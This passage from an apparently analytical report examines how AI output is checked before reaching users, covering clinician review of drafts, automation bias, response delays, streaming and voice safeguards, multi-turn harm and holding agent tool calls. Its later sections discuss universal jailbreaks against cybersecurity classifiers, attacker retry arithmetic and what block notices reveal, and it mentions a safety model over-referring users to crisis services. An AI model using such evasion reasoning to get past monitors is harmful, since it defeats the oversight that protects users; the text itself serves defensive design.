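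Ignoring drafts filters out some bad ones. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker counted the errors in 1,570 drafts. The 132 that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the ones they discarded. But a few kinds of error were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failure to tell the patient to seek more urgent care. A draft with that omission can still read well because everything it does say is true.

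*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in them. They caught false statements and omissions at about the same rate. In the paper's own tests, AI judges had particular trouble with omissions, and rewording their instructions or combining several votes did not solve the problem. A physician might therefore catch some omissions that software would miss, but would still miss most omissions.

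Review works much better in some other tasks. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that clinicians who were at the appointment can compare the note with what they remember. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a test of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed this error, but the least experienced one left it in.

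*For the record* covers simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, one clinician could review about 107 drafts in eight hours. A clinic with 300 drafts a day could review them all, but it would need three clinicians, which is expensive.

### Watching the conversation or holding the diagnosis

A patient describing symptoms to a chatbot needs the chatbot's next question within seconds, so a doctor can't spend 4.5 minutes reviewing every reply. Researchers at Google and their clinical partners have tried two ways to address this with AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses.

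*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at a Boston clinic in which a physician watched each of 100 patients' chats live over a shared screen. The physician could interrupt if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the advice might cause harm. Nobody had to stop a chat, though with only 100 chats the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The replies reached patients without a delay, so the physician corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. This arrangement saves no staff time because it needs one doctor per patient.

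The other method lets the chatbot ask its questions freely and holds only its medical advice for review. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested it in 60 scenarios with actors as patients. A second program checked each reply and rewrote any that gave personal medical advice. After the questions, the chatbot, AMIE, wrote a case summary and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician then edited the draft and either approved it or asked for a follow-up consultation.

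The review took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The physicians approved the message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of scenarios and made it worse in 21.7%. Independent physicians judged the final decision appropriate in only half the scenarios, most often faulting the reviewer's edits to the notes. Despite the hold, AMIE gave some personal medical advice during the chat in 10% of scenarios, before any physician had seen it.

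For a clinic, holding only the diagnosis is the more practical of the two methods, because the patient can have a normal conversation and the doctor can review the case between appointments. But the results also show that a reviewer can make a good answer worse, which becomes more likely as the AI improves.

### Attention and over-trust

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) cites research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. If one answer in 1,000 is unsafe, a reviewer who reads 1,440 answers in a shift will see one or two. OpenAI estimates that about nine in 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol answers involve harassment, so the same reviewer would see one roughly every eight shifts.

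Reviewers who read only flagged answers see unsafe ones far more often than those who read every answer. At the 1.94% false-alarm rate, about 4.5% of the flagged answers would be unsafe, or 65 per shift. The software therefore makes the reviewer's task both smaller and easier, but the reviewer never sees the unsafe answers it fails to flag.

Reviewers also tend to accept what a machine suggests, a habit called automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

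Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

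In both experiments the machine was wrong far more often than a good system would be. A reviewer of a better system would see fewer errors but also have more reason to trust the next answer without checking it.

### Making the reviewer's job easier

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when doing so took a little extra work. A review screen where approving an answer takes one click but correcting it means filling in five fields will therefore let more errors through.

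Length also makes answers harder to review. Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) had to scan long drafts for problems, and one described the AI's answers as "a maze of information". They found it less tiring to tell the AI what to change, although they then had to check that it had interpreted their instructions correctly. Vedadi and colleagues designed their review screen with help from ten physicians. The screen shows the case summary beside the full conversation, so a reviewer who doubts that the patient mentioned chest pain can look for the patient's own words.

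Reviewers can also work on the system instead of on single answers. Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers an AI coach for use between sessions. One model writes the coach's reply while another checks the client's message for danger. If it finds a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Clinicians later read a selection of conversations, mainly ones that software has flagged with poor scores. They confirmed problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones.

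These clinicians found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the company adjusted the model's threshold. They also noticed that the coach sided with clients too readily in quarrels. Either fault would have been hard to spot in a single reply, because one sympathetic remark about a difficult friend, for example, is harmless.

Scult and colleagues conclude that clinicians cannot review every reply at the necessary scale. Three of the five work for Grow Therapy, which would have to pay for the reviews. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or roughly 1,160 a day. That volume doesn't by itself rule out review, since a dozen clinicians could read every conversation if each one took five minutes. The wait is a stronger objection, because a client who is upset at midnight would need a clinician to approve each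 reply before the conversation could continue.

### Who gets to read the conversation

A caller to a phone-in has chosen to speak in public, and the operator hears only what the audience is about to hear. Someone who asks a chatbot about a miscarriage or a debt may not have told anyone else, and the reviewer might be the only other person who ever reads the conversation.

Reviewing only flagged answers reduces this intrusion but does not end it. At the 1.94% false-alarm rate, a person who gets ten answers a day would have one read by a stranger about every five days, nearly always unnecessarily. The reviewer often needs to read earlier messages too. For example, nobody can judge the answer "Yes, you should tell her tonight" without knowing what the user would tell her. Removing names helps, but a description of someone's job, town and illness may still identify them.

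Review before delivery makes privacy harder to protect in one respect, because a reviewer who is holding up an answer needs the text at once. A company that studies conversations afterwards can take a day to remove personal details or ask for permission.

Medical services have an advantage in reviewing answers because the reviewer can be someone the patient already confides in. At Grow Therapy, only the client's own therapist and designated quality staff can access conversations. In the Boston study, patients gave written consent and knew that a physician was watching, but some of those Brodeur and colleagues interviewed still worried about data privacy. A chat company reviewing answers would at least have to tell users beforehand, and some users would then leave out the most important detail.

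### When human review is worth the cost

The cost of catching one bad answer depends on how rare bad answers are. If a review costs *c*, a share *p* of the answers is bad and the reviewer catches a share *d* of those, each catch costs

*c* / (*p* × *d*)

If a doctor costs $120 an hour and spends 4.5 minutes on each draft, each review costs $9. If one draft in 100 contains a serious error and the doctor catches a third of these errors, each one caught costs $2,700. That is a reasonable price for preventing a serious injury, but too much for fixing awkward wording.

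If a chat service pays reviewers $18 an hour and they spend 20 seconds on each answer, each review costs ten cents. If nine answers in 100,000 contain harassment and the reviewers never miss one, the service spends about $1,100 for each one they catch. Few people would pay that much to spare one user an insult. If reviewers read only flagged answers, and one flag in 250 is correct, the cost per catch falls to $25.

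Human review before release therefore suits services that send hundreds or a few thousand answers a day, where a mistake could seriously hurt someone and the recipient can wait minutes or hours. It works best if the reviewer already knows the case, as a patient's own doctor does. A large chat service should reserve it for a small number of flagged answers on the most dangerous subjects, and use its other reviewers to find faults in the checkers.

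An answer that is both dangerous and urgent, such as a reply to someone who may be about to kill themselves, cannot wait for a reviewer. Instead, clinicians can approve a message in advance that includes a crisis line number, and the software can display it immediately.

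## How long people will wait, in text and in speech

A patient can wait hours for a doctor to approve a reply. Someone typing to a chatbot expects the first words within seconds, and someone talking to one expects them almost at once. With text, some of the checking can happen while the person is still reading earlier words, because models write much faster than people read.

### The time a reader gives the checker

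Suppose a model writes a 300-token answer, about 225 words, at 80 tokens per second. It finishes in 3.75 seconds, but a person who reads 240 words a minute, or four a second, takes about 56 seconds to read the answer. The table shows how much time this leaves for checking if every sentence has 20 words and the reader starts as soon as the first words appear. The times run from when the model starts writing.

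| Sentence | Model finishes it | Reader reaches it | Time left for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.3 s | At once | None |
| 2nd | 0.7 s | 5 s | 4.3 s |
| 3rd | 1.0 s | 10 s | 9.0 s |
| 6th | 2.0 s | 25 s | 23.0 s |
| 11th | 3.7 s | 50 s | 46.3 s |

A checker that takes three seconds per sentence would not keep this reader waiting after the first sentence. If the third sentence gives the time of the last ferry, the checker has nine seconds to compare it with the timetable before the reader reaches that sentence.

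The spare seconds would also allow a larger checker, but a larger one is not always better. Yu and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a large general model, as a checker on the BeaverTails answers. It stopped 24.6% of the harmless answers, while SentGuard, a far smaller model trained for the job, stopped 7.9%. GPT-5.5 also caught fewer of the unsafe answers within two chunks than SentGuard did.

Some people don't read from top to bottom. Someone who asks for a budget may look at the total first, and someone who asks for a cover letter may copy it without reading it. If the checker takes three seconds per sentence, the person copying the letter waits about half a minute for the whole letter when sentences are checked one at a time, but under seven seconds when they are checked at the same time.

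The first sentence has no spare time for checking. The designer can give it a quicker check or make the reader wait for it. Holding it for two seconds also gives the checker more time for every later sentence, because the reader reaches each one two seconds later.

### The limits of 0.1, 1 and 10 seconds

Interface designers have an old rule of thumb for how long users will wait. Nielsen (2023), in *The Need for Speed in AI*, traces it to his 1993 book on usability and Robert Miller's 1968 recommendations. If a computer responds within 0.1 seconds, users feel that they caused the result themselves, as when they press a key and a letter appears. If it takes up to one second, they notice the delay but keep their train of thought. They can stay focused on the task for about ten seconds, after which their minds wander and they have to find their place again.

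Nielsen used an image generator that took about 90 seconds per picture. By the time each picture arrived, he could not remember exactly what he had done with the settings.

By this rule, users would easily accept SentGuard's buffer, which delays the first words by about 0.15 seconds. They would feel they were waiting for the computer during the 2.5 seconds that NVIDIA's 200-token chunks take to fill, and holding a whole 1,000-token answer would exceed the ten-second limit. Nielsen recommends a simple "working on it" sign for waits of two to ten seconds and a progress bar for longer ones.

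### An experiment with delayed answers

The rule dates from a time when computers mostly did predictable things, such as opening a file. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, CHI 2026) tested how people react when a chatbot is slow.

The researchers recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month. Each participant did three short tasks using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Some tasks involved creating something, such as a slogan, and others involved giving advice, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. The server began generating each answer immediately but, as in a broadcast delay, kept it in a buffer until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed, depending on the participant's group. It then released the text at 25 tokens per second. No operator checked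 the text during the wait, and participants saw only a pulsing cursor.

The slower groups rated the answers as more thoughtful. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. Participants also found the answers more useful after nine seconds (6.44) than after two (6.19), but the 20-second group's ratings did not differ reliably from either. The wait had no clear effect on the other five ratings, which included clarity and trust, or on how many prompts people sent. NYU Tandon's summary, *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better*, slightly overstates the usefulness result by attributing it to longer waits in general.

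Many participants did not notice a delay. About 27% of the two-second group reported one, compared with 66% of the nine-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. Of the 140 people who noticed, 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, 14% suspected a technical fault, and 7% described it as frustrating, worrying or disruptive. Twelve people, seven of them in the 20-second group, changed how they worked, for instance by putting more into each prompt so they would wait less often.

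The participants had good reasons to be patient. The researchers paid them $4 for a session of about 25 minutes, and they had no deadline and no faster chatbot to switch to. They sent five or six prompts each, so even the 20-second group waited only about two minutes in total. After assigning people to groups, the researchers excluded 63 whose delays ran more than 20% longer than intended, so the remaining groups may be less alike than random assignment would have made them. No group had a delay below two seconds, so the results don't show how people would rate an answer that starts in half a second.

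These results contradict the ten-second limit less than they seem to. Nielsen's concern is that people lose track of what they were doing. Tan and colleagues put the instructions, the chat and the answer box on one page, so a participant whose mind wandered could reread the task. A programmer keeping track of three files and a half-finished idea would lose more by getting distracted.

Short delays also matter more when a task consists of many quick steps. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which an extra half-second delay on every action made people explore less of a dataset and notice less in it. Writing code with a tool that suggests the next line as the programmer types is closer to that task than to requesting a cover letter.

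### What a nine-second wait would allow

A nine-second wait is long enough for many chat answers to be written and checked in full before release, like a recorded broadcast. If the model takes 1.3 seconds to start and the check takes 0.2 seconds, 7.5 seconds remain for writing. At 80 tokens per second, the model can write 600 tokens in that time, or about 450 words. With a 20-second wait, the limit would be about 1,100 words.

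Few companies are likely to do this for every answer. Tan and colleagues note that people using web search prefer the faster of two pages even when the content is identical, and chatbot users can switch to a rival just as easily. Holding the whole answer makes more sense when a mistake would be serious, as with medicine doses. Someone asking how much paracetamol to give a child would probably accept a nine-second wait, especially if the screen explained it.

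A user who sees only a cursor during the delay may think the model is reasoning, and so give the answer more credit than it deserves. In the experiment, participants rated answers as more thoughtful when the wait was longer, even though the same model wrote all of them. Trust did not rise with the wait. A notice such as "Checking this answer" would also prevent this misunderstanding by telling the user what the delay is for.

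Irregular delays may bother people more than regular ones. Each participant in the experiment had the same wait every time, whereas OpenAI's pause on suspicion interrupts only a few answers. Tan and colleagues cite research by Riemer and colleagues, which found that an unexpectedly slow response can reduce confidence in a system. Even if the average added wait is tiny, the few users who experience a pause may think something has broken.

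### Output that is complete before anyone sees it

A check adds proportionally less to the wait when a product is already slow. Tan and colleagues chose 20 seconds partly because models that reason before answering can take about that long. A 0.2-second check would lengthen that wait by 1%. The software can check the reasoning during the wait, but if the answer then streams, it needs its own buffer.

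A research report that takes ten minutes to produce can go through a one-minute check while the user is probably doing something else. In that minute, a checker can open some of the sources and see whether they support the report's claims. There isn't time to do that before showing the first sentence of a chat answer.

An image is finished and ready to check within a few seconds or minutes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one model that reviews the request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, which can read both text and pictures, examines anything the user has supplied and then the finished image. If the image breaks the rules, the software blocks it before the user sees it.

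OpenAI tested these safeguards with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. With the larger of two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe image anyway. The safeguards blocked 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09% produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen. The safeguards therefore stopped about 95% of the cases that needed stopping. This figure combines all the safeguards, so some blocks may have come before there was an image to inspect.

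The safeguards stopped over 99% of the sexual images that needed stopping, but only 78% of those involving violent or nonviolent wrongdoing. A checker can usually see that a picture is sexual, but whether a picture of a bank letter is a forgery or a prop for a school play depends on what the user plans to do with it, so looking at it for longer would not help much. The test also used only prompts meant to cause trouble, so it did not measure how often the safeguards block harmless images, such as birthday cards.

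A final check can lose its benefit if an image generator shows users the picture before it is finished. Nielsen praised Midjourney, another image generator, for displaying a rough picture that gradually sharpens. He could tell that his picture of a snail would probably be acceptable before it was half finished. If it had been a fake nude of a real person, he could have recognised that early too. A company that relies on a check at the end should show a progress bar instead, or check each preview before displaying it.

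A video's frames also have to be checked as a sequence. A frame of a man holding a cup and another of the same man lying on the floor may both be harmless alone, but together they could show a poisoning. The checker therefore needs the frames in order, and the sound as well. If the user has already waited two minutes for the clip, another ten seconds of checking adds little to the wait.

Overnight batch jobs leave the most time for inspection. Suppose a model finishes writing 10,000 product descriptions for a shop at 3am, and the shop's website needs them at 8am. An automated checker that takes 1.5 seconds per description could check them all, one at a time, in just over four hours. A person who takes 20 seconds per description could read only 900 in the five hours available. The checker can also have the model rewrite a bad description and then check the new version, so that the website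 isn't missing a description.

### The pause between speakers

Conversation leaves far less time. Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap between speakers of about 0.2 seconds. Voice models have come close to this. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives an average response time of 0.32 seconds for speech.

In speech, even SentGuard's short buffer would use up most of the usual gap between turns before the system produced any sound. A two-second hold, which most participants in the chat experiment did not notice, would be ten times as long as that gap.

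Some voice systems pause before each reply. The first version of ChatGPT Voice passed each turn through three models. One turned the user's speech into text, another wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for programmers, recommends a chain of this kind for customer support and for work with many approvals, because the software can check the reply before it generates any speech. A bank could use one to check a refund decision before the caller hears it. Each turn is then a recorded release, and the drawback is the pause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) calls the responses of these chained systems "slow and stilted".

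### Speech generated ahead of playback

A turn-based voice model takes in and produces sound directly, which shortens the pause, but it still waits for the user to stop talking before it replies. Once it starts, it can generate speech faster than the loudspeaker plays it, so the software can check speech that the user has not yet heard.

If the model generates speech *m* times as fast as it plays, then after *t* seconds of playback the reserve is

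(*m* − 1) × *t*

seconds long. With *m* at 3, the model has generated 12 seconds of speech by the time the user has heard four, which leaves eight seconds in reserve. With *m* at 1, there is no reserve at all.

Speaking a reply usually takes longer than generating its transcript, and OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* explains how programmers can use the extra time. By default, the software checks the transcript after every 100 characters and again at the end, so it can often cut off the reply before the user hears the bad part.

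The opening is again the hardest part to protect. A hundred characters is about 19 words, which take 7.5 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. If *m* is 3, the model generates them in 2.5 seconds, so the user hears about six words before the first check begins. The next 19 words are safer, because the model finishes them 2.5 seconds before the user starts to hear them.

Programmers can change the interval between checks, but a long interval wastes the reserve. OpenAI uses 500 characters in a sample configuration, and at that setting the caller would hear about 31 words before the first check. A shorter interval at the start would help. Briefly holding the first few words would also help, but the caller would hear silence during the hold.

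After a check fails, the audio still has to be stopped. With one type of connection, OpenAI's software clears the waiting audio automatically, but with another, the programmer's app has to stop the playback. If the programmer forgets this step, the user will hear the fault even if the checker detects it in time, much as viewers of the Arizona car chase saw what Shepard Smith had asked the control room to cut.

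These checks also cover only the words. A transcript of "I know where you live" looks the same whether the voice is cheerful or threatening. The transcript of the user's side can arrive after the model has begun to reply, and OpenAI warns that it is only a rough guide to what the user said. If the reply is "Yes, you can take both", a checker that does not yet have the question cannot identify which medicines the user means. Programmers can turn off automatic replies and inspect the user's words first, but this makes the pause longer.

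### When the model listens while it talks

OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, and its *Deployment safety* index now lists a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1. GPT-Live is a full-duplex voice model, so it listens and talks at the same time. It decides many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt.

A full-duplex model has a smaller reserve of prepared speech, because what it should say next depends on what the user is doing now. If GPT-Live is describing a restaurant and the user murmurs "no, the other one", any speech it had prepared about the first restaurant is useless. A turn-based model would also have to discard its reserve at that point, but a checker could have used the reserve until then. To take account of everything it hears within 0.2 seconds, a full-duplex model must commit to no more than 0.2 seconds of speech at a time, which is about half a word and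 too little for any checker to judge.

Users like the result, so companies have little reason to put the delay back. OpenAI reports that people strongly preferred GPT-Live to its turn-based predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, in conversations of five to ten minutes. In OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the language-learning company Speak reports that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than it did with earlier turn-based systems.

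Without a useful reserve, the safeguards have to act during the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes live checks on both sides of the conversation. If the system detects possibly unsafe content, it can steer the model towards a safer reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help as text. In higher-risk cases it can end the call. Separate monitors for biological and chemical weapons can also interrupt or end a call, and OpenAI may make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it.

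All these measures limit what comes next, but the user has already heard whatever triggered them. They work well against a long set of dangerous instructions, because the first sentence is of little use without the rest, but badly against a single cruel remark to someone already in distress. The card does not report how quickly the system reacts or how many words a user typically hears first.

The model's training therefore matters more in speech than in text, because it has to prevent the faults that a buffer would otherwise catch. OpenAI tested its voice models on difficult recordings from users who had agreed to share them. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 out of 1 on self-harm, compared with 0.89 for the older Advanced Voice Mode, and 0.97 on illicit behaviour, compared with 0.74. On emotional reliance it scored 0.82, below the older model's 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant.

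The comparison favours GPT-Live somewhat, because OpenAI built the test around cases that the older models had handled poorly. A new model that was no better overall would still probably get some of those right. The scores also come from hard cases, so they don't show how often GPT-Live makes mistakes in an ordinary chat.

### Checking an answer while the conversation continues

GPT-Live regains some time for inspection by handing harder questions to another model. If a user asks it to compare three mortgages, it can pass the work to a model such as GPT-5.5 and keep talking until the result is ready. That model's safeguards apply to its part of the work. Users who want more reasoning can also choose a slower setting, Medium or High, so some people evidently accept a wait in speech when they know what they will gain.

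Programmers who build on GPT-Live-1 can add their own check before an answer is spoken. In OpenAI's code example, the app waits for the coding agent Codex to finish its answer, then sends it to GPT-Live-1 to say aloud. A checker could read the whole answer before the app sends it. Meanwhile, the voice model might fill the wait by asking how long the user plans to stay in the house, much as a radio station plays a jingle while its delay refills.

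The check would cover only the text that the app passes to GPT-Live-1. The model still determines how that text is spoken, and could leave out a warning or get a figure wrong.

Many of the most sensitive conversations never reach the second model. Someone who says that nobody would miss them needs an immediate reply, and the voice model gives one with no finished text for a checker to read. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted the support ChatGPT offers in text, including details of crisis helplines that experts have vetted.

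## Where interaction breaks the comparison

Holding a chatbot's output for inspection makes the user wait every time, whereas a seven-second broadcast delay doesn't slow down a radio phone-in, because the host and the caller hear each other without the delay.

### Who hears the delay

Telos Alliance's *PDM Operator's Manual* (2019), the handbook for an American delay unit, describes the normal wiring. The studio's mixing desk feeds the delay unit, which feeds the transmitter. The host and producer listen to the desk's output, before the delay. Callers hear the studio over the phone through a "mix-minus", which is the programme without the caller's own voice. A host presenting from outside the studio needs a similar feed. Telos Alliance explains in its guide to connecting phone systems that this host cannot follow the callers by listening to the station, because the host has to hear them before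 the delay.

Suppose an engineer put the seven-second delay into the phone line instead of the broadcast. The host's question would reach the caller after seven seconds, and the caller's reply would take another seven to come back, so the host would wait at least 14 seconds for each answer.

A broadcast delay lets the host and caller talk without waiting because it protects only the audience, who are not taking part. The host still hears every insult in full. A chatbot user is both caller and audience, since their questions shape what the model writes and the check is supposed to protect them. The software therefore cannot withhold an answer from the user until the check ends without also pausing the conversation.

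The comparison works again if someone other than the user will receive the result. A teacher who writes a worksheet with a chatbot can see every draft immediately, and a colleague can check the finished worksheet before the pupils get it. That check protects the pupils without slowing the teacher's conversation with the chatbot, but it doesn't protect the teacher from anything harmful in the drafts.

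### Waits that add up

A radio audience pays for the delay once. A three-hour programme with a seven-second delay starts seven seconds late and ends seven seconds late. A chatbot user usually needs one answer before writing the next message, so the holds add up. If each of *n* turns waits *D* seconds, the total added wait is

*n* × *D*

A five-second hold on each output adds 100 seconds over 20 turns. An agent that takes 200 steps, each depending on the one before, would finish about 17 minutes later. If each step takes three seconds without the hold, the job takes about 27 minutes instead of ten.

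Someone who spends half an hour reading and typing may not mind losing 100 seconds to checks. An agent does not pause to read, so the delay from its checks is more noticeable.

Faster checks remove most of this delay. At SentGuard's average of 36 milliseconds, 200 checks take 7.2 seconds. It also helps to check closely only when something looks suspicious, as OpenAI does when it pauses an answer. If 1% of steps trigger a five-second pause, the average 200-step job loses ten seconds. But if the steps are independent, 87% of those jobs will pause at least once. That is tolerable if software clears the pause in five seconds, but not if the job has to wait for a person.

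Mistakes accumulate in the same way. A checker that wrongly ended the job at one step in 1,000 would spoil about 18% of 200-step jobs. Splitting the work among ten agents running in parallel would cut the added wait to 100 seconds, but the checker could still be wrong at any of the 200 steps.

### The conversation after a cut

When a radio operator cuts a swear word, the host and caller carry on because both heard it, and only the listeners miss it. In a chat, removing part of the AI's reply leaves a gap in the conversation itself, and the user's next message may be about that gap.

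Suppose someone asks how to clear a blocked drain. The model suggests a plunger, then a wire, and then a mixture of cleaning products that gives off toxic gas. The app streams the answer, and a checker stops it just after the user reads about the mixture. The user then asks, "Is the last one safe for old pipes?"

The app now has to decide which record of the conversation to send the model. If the record still includes the mixture, the model may discuss it again, and the checker may have to stop it again. If the app has deleted that passage, the last suggestion in the record is the wire. The model may reply that "it" is perfectly safe, meaning the wire, and the user may take this as approval of the toxic mixture.

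Anthropic tells programmers that after a classifier stops a streamed answer, the app must remove or rephrase the turn that caused the problem, or clear the whole history. Otherwise the refusals continue. Anthropic's sample code clears everything, which is the simplest option, but a user who has described their tax affairs over 20 turns loses all of that context. A false alarm therefore does more damage late in a conversation than at the start.

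Software can also fail to notice that an answer was cut off. Anthropic returns a stopped answer as a successful response with a "refusal" label, not as an error. A program that checks only for errors could treat a partial answer as complete and pass it to the next step of a job.

A clear notice prevents much of this confusion. The app could replace the passage with "A safety check removed a suggestion about mixing cleaning products" and put the same line in the model's record. The model could then warn the user against the mixture. A buffer also helps, because it lets the app remove the passage from both places before the user reads any of it.

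### Harm spread over many turns

Some harm is visible only across several answers. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a certain gym opens. The next day he asks which bus goes from there to a particular street, and a week later he asks how long a restraining order lasts. The chatbot can properly answer each question on its own, but together the questions suggest he may be following someone. A checker that reads one answer at a time would miss this even if it had an hour for each.

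OpenAI argues in its GPT-5.6 system card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. In biology, it expects an attacker to need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their situation. In cybersecurity, it says meaningful help takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns". OpenAI expects the attacker's effort to rise exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak.

Whether they do depends on what happens after a block. If a check misses a share *m* of dangerous requests, and its misses are independent, then *k* requests in a row get through with probability

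*m*<sup>*k*</sup>

The system missed 19.4% of OpenAI's deliberately hard cybersecurity examples. At that rate, five requests in a row would get through about once in 3,600 tries. But this assumes that one block ends the attempt. If an attacker can retry each step, each one takes about five tries, so the total grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and 50 steps take about 258 tries. That attacker would also be blocked about 208 times, which the company should easily notice if it counts blocks.

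This is a reason to track accounts as well as check answers. OpenAI's automated systems look for unsafe patterns across conversations. When an account reaches a set level of risk, the company may review it more closely, sometimes using a human reviewer. It can then block more of the account's requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. OpenAI admits this is a "coarse tool" that can catch honest defenders too.

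The argument from many steps is weaker if the misses are not independent. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each, so an attacker who has one doesn't face a new obstacle at each step. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of the GPT-5.6 cybersecurity safeguards, often within hours, and some allowed long agent tasks. Its testers had information that real attackers would lack.

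OpenAI's own automated search gave a more encouraging result, though for only one attack. With blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model solve 83% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solved 10% with the safeguards on, and none after OpenAI fixed the gaps.

Software can check the whole conversation while the user is typing, because the harmful pattern it looks for builds up over many turns, so the check does not have to fit inside a delay. Rereading everything at each of 200 equal steps means processing about 100 times as much text as reading each step once. Rereading at every tenth step cuts this to about ten times as much, but up to nine more steps may go through before the next check. Stopping at step 60 still prevents a harm that requires all 200 steps, but the check comes too late if a single cruel remark does the damage.

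### What a block tells the user

A listener who notices a jump in a radio programme can do little with that knowledge, but a chatbot user who sees a block learns that something in the conversation set off a check, and can send another message. An honest user can then explain what they meant, but someone with bad intentions gets the same information.

If a chat service delays only the answers it flags as suspicious, users can infer from a delay that an answer was flagged. A radio delay is the same for everyone, so it reveals nothing. A chat service could hide which answers it had flagged by delaying every answer by the same amount, but then all its users would wait, and they could still tell when an answer was blocked.

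With each refusal, Anthropic sends the app a category, such as "cyber", and often a sentence of explanation. This is enough for a student to understand why an answer stopped and try another model, but it does not identify the words that set off the classifier. OpenAI also withholds detail from the public. Unlike ordinary users, the UK AI Security Institute's testers could see how the classifiers had labelled their messages as they worked.

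A notice that names the subject and suggests what to do next is probably the best compromise, because most people who see one will have done nothing wrong. The exact words should go in the report to the company's own reviewers. Radio stations already keep such records. Telos Alliance's delay unit saves a recording of whatever the operator dumps, with a little of the programme before and after it, and can email it to the station's managers. If a caller complains, the station can show what it removed and why.

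### Holding an action before it runs

An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a request such as "cancel order 4417", and ordinary software carries it out. A checker has to inspect the request before the software acts on it. An app can delete a paragraph that the user has not read yet, but once an order is cancelled, the customer may already have lost a sale price.

Documentation from Cisco, the network equipment company, describes a program that sits between an app and a model and handles text and tool calls differently. When set to block, it normally holds the first 1,024 bytes of an answer, roughly 190 words, and scans them for known danger signs. It then releases the text, so the user can start reading before the answer is finished, and scans again after about every 500 characters. These scans only match fixed patterns, because asking a language model to judge each chunk would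 take too long. The agent cannot act early, because the program holds a tool call until the model has finished writing and the call has passed its own inspection.

Microsoft does something similar in Copilot Studio, its software for building agents. According to Microsoft (2026), before an agent uses a tool, Copilot Studio sends the proposed action and the results of earlier steps to Microsoft Defender, a security service. If Defender finds a threat, the agent stops immediately. The earlier results matter because "send this file to Anna" may be harmless or a serious leak, depending on which file the agent has just opened.

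Customers can also connect an outside checker, but it has only one second to respond. Microsoft says that if no response arrives in time, the agent treats the action as approved, so the hold expires as a radio delay does. That may be acceptable when the agent is looking up a colleague's holiday dates, but it should not make a bank transfer without the checker's approval.

OpenAI's software lets programmers require a person's approval before an agent uses a particular tool. The run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call, which in OpenAI's example would cancel a customer's order. If each response takes a minute, requiring approval for all 200 steps of a job would add more than three hours, but requiring it only for the four steps that can't be undone would add four minutes.

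Automated checks can cover the rest. OpenAI lets programmers attach them to a tool so they run before and after every use. A check that runs afterwards cannot undo the action, but it can keep a bad result out of the next step. OpenAI's separate check on finished output runs only for the last agent in a chain, so it would not stop an email that an earlier agent had already sent.

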